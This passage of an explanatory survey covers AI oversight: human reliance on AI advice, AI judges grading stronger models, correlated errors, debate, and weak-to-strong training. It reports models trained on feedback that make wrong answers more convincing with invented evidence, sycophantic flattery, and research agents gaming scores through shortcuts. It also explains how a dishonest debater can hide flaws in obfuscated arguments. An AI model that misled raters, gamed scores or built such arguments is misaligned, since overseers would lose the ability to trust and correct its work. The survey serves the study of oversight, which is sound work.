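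*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several randomized trials in medicine. In one, by Everett and others (2026), AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. In another, by Jabbour and others, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not solve the problem.

### Showing the evidence or the verdict

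Jain and colleagues also tested whether people rely on an AI more sensibly when they see only part of its work. They divided paid online raters into ten groups. One checked sentences without help, and most of the others saw some combination of the AI checker's search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, raters who saw only search results and quotations did best, judging 73.3% correctly. When the AI's verdict, which they didn't see, was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. The size of the benefit from evidence is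 a little uncertain because Jain and colleagues report 69.3% overall accuracy for unaided raters, but their separate figures for right and wrong verdicts average about 67%.

A confidence score may also have made raters too trusting. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw its verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters, while those who saw only the verdict did not. Every score on these sentences was 62% or lower, which should have made raters cautious. However, the difference between the two groups that saw the verdict may be due to chance.

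The best kind of help also changed as raters became more skilled. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer helped raters on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Xu and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the low-confidence questions, this raised the raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. So raters improved mainly by adopting the model's right answers rather than by catching its wrong ones. They also tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was right.

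Xu and colleagues also had the model break questions into parts and pass the low-confidence parts to people. This helped with some reading and fact-finding tasks but not with detecting deception. In one conversation about gardening, the parts covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so a person who answered only the questions the model selected could miss deception.

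In a larger comparison, assistance made people's mistakes more like the model's. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 raters to 3,957 questions. Unaided groups of three were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Groups shown up to three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6% of those questions, though they did 7.3 percentage points better on questions that Sonnet got right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so the total alone would not have revealed the loss. The researchers did not randomly assign raters to these conditions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

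The raters saw the candidates in random order with no confidence scores, so they weren't simply following a ranking. Even so, on one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a candidate chose the right one, which is worse than picking at random. Answers that a model favors may also look more plausible to people. If so, showing people alternatives won't do much to help them catch the model's mistakes.

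Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and those of unaided people would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But it was hard to know when to choose the human answer. A model's confidence helps with this if it has high *discriminability*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Sonnet's stated confidence had a discriminability of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-model pairings. Even with the best-performing selection rule for each, the combined answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

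*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. This may be why quotations helped Jain's raters, who could compare a quotation with the sentence themselves. The same paper cites evidence that people rely on an AI less blindly if they decide before seeing its answer. But Chanda's doctors decided first and still gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

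### Why easy questions are a poor test

People often try an AI on questions they can check, then trust it on questions they can't. This works reasonably well for judging people when the skills are related. For example, someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. But good performance on easy questions doesn't show where an agent will start to fail. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 98.3% of one set of short factual questions and 19.3% of a set of expert-level academic ones, so a user who tried only the factual questions would have had no warning of the drop.

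How easy a task is for people is also a poor guide to how easy it is for AI. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Across 19 kinds of task, the harder a task was for people, the easier it tended to be for AI models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, so an AI that solves a hard mathematical problem may still miscount objects in a picture.

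The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues used sets of four close variants of a question and calculated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. The five models averaged 86%. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong every time.

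This clustering makes spot checks less informative. Among the twelve best models, in most sets of four questions with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A judge who tried only those three would have had no warning about the fourth.

These failure rates are probably higher than for simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. Individual people were right on 90.8% of the questions they tried, and nobody tested whether they would give the same answers again.

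### Votes on anonymous chatbots

A public vote can pool the experience of many users, each of whom sees only a few of a model's answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it. The votes produce ratings much like those in chess. *RSI Arena* (2026) fits ratings in the same way, and on its scale a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them.

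Chess has rules that determine the winner, but on Chatbot Arena the winner is whichever answer the voter prefers, and a voter who doesn't know the right answer can prefer a wrong one. *RSI Arena* reports that people prefer longer and more formatted answers. Chatbot Arena has shown ratings corrected for style by default since May 2025, but this correction doesn't identify which answer was true. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that such votes favor answers that seem helpful and put only weak pressure on models to be factually correct.

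Users' votes are also a better measure of how models compare than of how good any one model is. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. In fourteen pairs that came up often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, so new voters can't fully explain the rise. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the better model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that better models had raised people's standards. A user may therefore feel that a chatbot has got worse when only her standards have changed.

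Companies can also affect the rankings by choosing what to publish. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts a finding from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one. If luck typically moves a rating by 10 points, the highest-rated of ten equally good versions will look about 15 points better than it is.

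### Training for approval

Developers also use people's preferences to train models, most commonly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People first judge a sample of a model's answers. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Suppose the first model is right at rate $q$, and people approve its right answers at rate $t$ and its wrong ones at rate $f$. The share of answers they approve is

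$$qt + (1-q)f$$

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more convincing. If half the answers are wrong, raising $f$, the share of wrong answers that people approve, from 40% to 65% adds 12.5 percentage points to the approval rate, even if no more answers are right.

In an early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using three sources of reward. 35 paid readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The models' accuracy barely changed in training, but people approved more of their answers, including more of the wrong ones.

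| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests the students wrote. Wen and colleagues found that the students spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes.

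Approval also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. If people approve 80% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones, their approval roughly doubles the odds that an answer is right. If they instead approve 65% of wrong ones, their approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identified serious problems with the original experiment. The training code had cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model had not seen the stories. They fixed both problems in one of the two story experiments and used a newer model. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training, with no sign that it was getting higher rewards by misleading the reward model. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the programming model, and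 they still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

Wen's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. They are better evidence of what happens when the source of the reward can't check the answers. A reward model that never sees the story can respond only to how plausible an argument sounds. Human raters may be in much the same position when they judge work they don't understand.

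*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

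### When a good argument is weak evidence

AI can also be more persuasive than expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

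The AI's advantage in the policy debates came mainly from how much it could write. It sent about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

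Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions get convincing arguments more often than false ones do. If an agent can argue equally well for either side, the listener learns nothing from being convinced. This experiment used policy positions, which have no agreed correct answers, so it doesn't show how well AI can argue for a false answer to a factual question. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which suggests that accuracy did little to make the arguments more persuasive.

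This weakens one of the few tests Goldman thought a novice could apply to an expert's arguments, which is whether the expert can answer the other side's points. In these conversations, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a quarter of an hour. A system that can produce claims this quickly will rarely lack a reply, whether or not it is right. Preschoolers can learn to discount a confident speaker who has been wrong before, but listeners can't do this if they can't tell which claims were false.

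She can start one by checking some of the claims herself. If 30% of them are false and she checks three at random, she has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim. She should choose the claims herself, because an agent that wanted to mislead her would point her to true ones. Even if all three are true, the answer can still leave out the most important fact.

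## AI judges grading models stronger than themselves

People can check only a small share of what AI systems write, so developers have other AI models grade much of the rest. They use the grades to decide which answers to train a model on, or which version of a system to keep. A new model may be stronger than every model available to grade it.

### A judge that has to solve the problem itself

Chen and colleagues work out how well a judge with no answer key can separate right answers from wrong ones by comparing each answer with its own. They measure this by discriminability (AUC), counting a tie between a right answer and a wrong one as half.

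Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers. The judge works out its own answer, ignoring the one it is grading, and is right with probability $c$. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the $k-1$ wrong answers. It gives the answer it is grading a score of 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

A right answer therefore scores 1 with probability $c$. A wrong answer scores 1 only if the judge has made the same mistake, which has probability $f = (1-c)/(k-1)$. The judge orders the two correctly if the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and it ties them if both get the same score, so

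$$\text{AUC} = c(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[cf + (1-c)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - f)$$

Substituting for $f$ gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

With four options, a judge that guesses is right 25% of the time ($c = 0.25$) and has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is 0.6 for a judge that is right 40% of the time and 0.8 for one that is right 70% of the time. When answers are free text, two independent mistakes almost never match, so the AUC rises to $(1+c)/2$, which is 0.7 for the judge that is right 40% of the time.

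The strength of the judged model doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how often a rejected answer is actually wrong. When the judge that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions grades a model that is right on half of them, 75% of the answers it rejects are wrong. When it grades a model that is right on 95%, only about 14% are wrong, because most of the rejections now come from the judge's own mistakes.

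Chen and colleagues exempt tasks that are easy to check and restrict the formula to grading without a rubric or outside evidence. The formula also assumes that the judge learns nothing from the answer it is grading. In practice, reading a stronger model's reasoning may lead the judge to the right answer, or presumably to a wrong one.

### Results on mathematics and factual questions

To test the formula, Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet grade answers from Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku worked from written instructions that an optimization program kept revising, and with that help it did better than Sonnet alone. On research mathematics, for example, 41% of Haiku's answers were right, while Sonnet solved only 27% of the problems.

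A judge can seem better at grading than it is by noticing which questions are easy, because most right answers are to easy questions. Chen and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question. They also had Haiku grade its own factual answers.

| Task | Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Ceiling from the formula | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
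| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Sonnet could not usefully judge mathematics but was fairly good at judging factual questions. Four judges from other developers showed the same pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 on mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions. Two of the AUCs on factual questions were above the formula's ceiling, but this comparison pooled all the questions, which inflates the AUC.

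On a set of four-option graduate science questions, two of these judges, DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B, beat chance at answering but not at grading. They answered 37% and 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, but their grading AUCs were 0.48 and 0.47, slightly below the chance level of 0.5. Chen and colleagues therefore treat above-chance accuracy ($c > 1/k$) as necessary but not sufficient for a useful judge.

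Published test scores can make a judge look much more competent than it is. Sonnet scored 84.0% on the science questions, excluding those where it reached its length limit before answering. Counting those as failures lowered its score to 62.6%. It scored 54.7% on similar but newer questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.89 for the highest of these scores and 0.70 for the lowest.

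Chen and colleagues also let judges decide which revisions of Haiku's instructions to keep. In mathematics, Haiku answered 23.8% of questions correctly when a judge chose the revisions, 35.0% when they were chosen at random, and 36.3% when an answer key decided. On factual questions, a judge with an AUC of 0.735 never accepted a harmful revision, but it rejected 44% of the good ones and did no better overall than random choice. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each version only two or three times.

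### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the judge and the judged model make their mistakes independently. Let $\rho$ be how often the judge reaches the same wrong answer when the judged model is wrong. Chen and colleagues show that the AUC is then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + c - \rho}{2}$$

If $c$ is 0.4 and $\rho$ is 0.6, the AUC is 0.4, which is worse than chance. The judge approves 60% of wrong answers and only 40% of right ones, so a developer would do better to reverse its verdicts. In this extreme case, the judge copies the model's mistake on every question the judge fails to solve.

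Real models fall somewhere between this and independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if their errors were random. At that rate, a judge that is right on 40% of the questions its target gets wrong would match the target's wrong answer on about 60% of the rest, so $\rho$ is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Its AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.52, only slightly better than chance.

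Shared mistakes may have weakened Haiku's grading of its own answers. If they explain the whole gap between its measured AUC and the ceiling, Haiku approved about 37% of its own wrong answers. On the same assumption, Sonnet approved about 10% of them. Sonnet judged Haiku's answers better than Haiku did, even though it knew fewer of the facts.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This judge overrated weaker models, whose mistakes it often shared. It underrated stronger ones, much as the people in Dunning's experiments mistook a perfect test for an average one.

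Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove this favoritism. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), nine judges graded 39 models, and each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

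Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. Raw agreement can't show this, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they are unrelated. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

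One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. $\kappa$ tended to be higher among more accurate models.

More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as $n$ correlated ones is roughly

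$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

where $r$ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges it comes to 1.4. Their agreement is therefore worth much less than three separate votes, as with Goldman's disciples.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of pairs, and each judge is independently wrong on 4%. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46, because accurate judges would usually all disagree with the key where it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key hardly affected the correlation among ten less accurate judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels would matter less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge, and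 lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause.

A much weaker judge may have an advantage because it makes different mistakes from the model it grades. In Hossain's experiment, errors by leading models and by small downloadable ones had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a small judge is less accurate, though more independent. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only the three leading models from different companies did better still, at 93.3%.

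### Judging a correction one could not make

If judging depends on solving, a model should judge worst where it can't find the answer itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested a version of this in which models corrected answers. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests, mainly about programming and mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash add an error to each. In one example, a database command that should have deleted inactive accounts deleted every account. Models then tried to improve the flawed answers, without help or with feedback that explained the fix.

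The researchers took cases where a small model, Qwen3-8B, had fixed the error with feedback but not without it. They showed both revisions to Gemini 3 Flash and asked which was better. Gemini chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

The drop fits Chen's account, but 72.2% is still well above chance, so the judge could often recognize a correction it had failed to produce. The errors it couldn't fix were probably also subtler, and so harder for any model to judge. The result therefore doesn't prove that the judge was less accurate on these errors because it couldn't fix them.

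A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse on revisions by Gemini 3 Flash. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time. In the other cases, it called a tie or chose the revision that was still wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which they think swayed the judge.

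But when an AI judge compared the original answers with versions containing a planted error, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. The two texts were almost identical, so comparing them made the error easy to find. Errors are harder to find when comparing two separate revisions, which differ in dozens of places, most of which don't matter.

### Ranking models that all got the answer right

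Comparing answers side by side can also show which model is more capable when both answers are correct. Developers need a way to do this because many older tests are now *saturated*, meaning that models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to learn more from these tests by looking at how models reached their answers. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each new group of eight models, they used seven or eight models of known ability from the previous half-year as references. They kept the questions that the three best reference models all answered correctly, and gave the judge only correct answers. The judge was one of those three reference models, so it was often weaker than the new models it assessed.

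In each comparison, the judge saw a new model's answer and a reference model's answer to the same question, usually with the reasoning behind them, and chose the one it thought came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders and never compared two new models. The researchers then used its choices to predict how the new models would do on harder questions. They also tried having the judge rate each answer on its own, on a scale of 1 to 10.

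| Method | Average squared error, all subjects | Coding | Cybersecurity | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers in pairs | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Rating answers one at a time | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Assuming new models equal the average reference | 1.37 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.32 |

Pairwise comparison had the lowest error in every subject, but its advantage over the assumption in the bottom row was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. In those subjects, models act over many steps, so two successful attempts can look quite different.

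Chen's formula doesn't describe this kind of judging, because all the answers are right and a judge that only checked for agreement would score them the same. The judge here must be using some other sign of ability. In one of the researchers' examples, GLM-5.2, a new model, and gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker reference, both solved a quantum mechanics problem. The judge gave each a 6 when it rated them separately. When it compared them, it chose GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first, because GLM-5.2 had derived the result and gpt-oss-20b had recalled it. The judge didn't notice a slip in GLM-5.2's derivation.

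A ranking can be right despite mistakes like that because it combines many comparisons. Suppose a judge picks the better of two models on only 60% of questions, and its errors are independent. Over 100 questions, the better model will win a majority about 97% of the time. This averaging doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one particular answer is right. Comparing two answers to the same question also cancels anything that affects both scores equally, such as an easy question or a judge that gives 6s too easily.

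The reference models help too, because they show how strongly the judge responds to a real difference in ability. If a new model wins a share $w$ of its comparisons with a reference model of ability $\theta_r$, its estimated ability is approximately

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta_r + \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

where $s$ is the judge's sensitivity, which the researchers estimate from comparisons among the reference models. Suppose a reference that is one unit better than another wins 75% of their comparisons, which makes $s$ about 1.1. A new model that wins 90% of its comparisons with a reference at 0.5 is then about two units better, at 2.5. As with Elo ratings, this can place a new model above every model the researchers have measured before.

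Pairwise predictions got no worse as the gap between new models and the best reference grew. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that judges can't discriminate between levels far above their own, though only for models about half a year newer than their judges. The method failed with older references. For science questions in early 2026, the average squared error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023.

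The method also failed when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, developers released many models that reason at length before answering. Judges from late 2024 underestimated these models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the long reasoning from the judges reduced the squared error by only about half. More comparisons wouldn't necessarily have helped, because averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

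Even in good conditions, the predictions are fairly coarse. In science, the typical error was about 0.5, while the eight early-2026 models only ranged from about 1.2 to 1.8 in ability. If a model doesn't show its full ability on a test, the result is only a lower bound on what it can do.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's answers

A weak model can sometimes help a stronger one improve without being able to grade it. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested this by using a weak model's answers as training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

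$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 90% with correct labels and 75% with weak ones, the PGR is 0.5.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confidence in its own predictions. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already learned much of what it needs in earlier training, and that the weak model's labels only have to draw it out. The method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer, the task closest to training a model on human judgments.

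Goel and colleagues found that the weak model can contribute knowledge of its own. They looked at questions that the weak model answered correctly but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the weak model's labels instead, the strong model got 42.2% of these right. The gains were larger when the two models made different mistakes, so the growing similarity between models may make training on a weaker model's labels less useful as well.

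Burns and colleagues warned that their experiment could be easier than the real problem, because GPT-4 had learned from human writing that already contained human-level answers to tasks like these. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. A future model may also be very good at predicting what people think, which would make their mistakes easier to copy. In later research on image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that models recovered less of the gap as it widened. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that too many weak labels can eventually eliminate the gain.

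In 2026, Anthropic researchers had AI agents work on the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two people spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which chat responses people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

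The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could label answers without using the weak model's labels or the strong model's knowledge. The researchers could catch this because they had chosen tasks with known answers. The agents also relied on those answers to make progress, since they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Someone supervising a model on questions nobody can answer would not have these scores.

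## Debate and criticism as help for a weaker judge

A judge with no answer key may still do well if someone more capable looks for mistakes on her behalf. A homebuyer who can't assess a roof can hire a surveyor, and if he points out a damp patch, she can see it for herself. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having AI systems point out each other's mistakes. Two equally capable systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers train each to win.

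### How a debate works

In a debate, two systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and developers use the verdicts to train both. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one system.

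Irving and colleagues give the example of someone deciding where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, the judge can choose Bali. The judge has heard only one of many possible lines of argument, but if Bali had a worse flaw, Alice should have raised it.

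This inference depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that lies will tend to lose to an equally capable opponent, so training will favor honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test. An AI can be very persuasive even when many of its claims are false, but its debate opponent is just as persuasive and can point out the false ones.

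For some questions, a debater can always expose a lie. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and the judge can only add and test one number at a time. Alice has to split her total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half, and the two must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks that half, and Alice divides it again. After about 40 rounds only one number is left, and the judge settles the original claim by testing whether that number is prime.

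Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. Here, an amount of time or memory is *feasible* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge who gets an answer and supporting evidence from a single system can settle questions whose evidence can be checked in a feasible amount of time, a class called NP. By watching a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is probably much larger than NP, and includes working out perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy, because real debaters aren't perfect and a human judge may get even the last small step wrong.

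"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six random pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of these debates, but only 74.4% when the liar could switch to a different false digit during the game. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so all the evidence the judge saw was true.

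### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted to win the argument about primes. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always work this out. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that this happens in practice. They had people debate physics problems before human judges, and changed the rules to stop several tricks dishonest debaters used, such as evading questions or reinterpreting their earlier statements. But they found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

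Take, for example, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but its factors are very hard to find. A liar can argue that the number has no prime factors because there are none below some value $X$ and none above it. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would work in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. But they constructed less obvious obfuscated arguments for all the physics problems they were studying.

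To build an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater supports his answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. He then supports that claim in the same way, and repeats the process. After enough steps, he has probably assumed several false claims without knowing which ones are false, and together they make the wrong answer easy to defend. His opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a long honest argument, so the objection doesn't help the judge tell the two apart. Checking steps at random won't help her much either. If one step in a thousand is wrong, she has a 5% chance of finding it by checking fifty.

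Barnes and Christiano think this could be a serious limitation, because experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in small steps. A doctor may recognize a disease from having seen hundreds of cases, and there may be no short argument that would convince a patient.

### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with far more. But the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form people can check, so the judge loses the benefit of a short debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep debates short by giving the two sides different jobs.

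Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find a mistake. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one small enough for a human to judge. Alice gains points if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she wasn't. The number of points depends on the size of the error. She can also score in earlier rounds if Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit his probabilities for its parts.

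Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw in her obfuscated argument.

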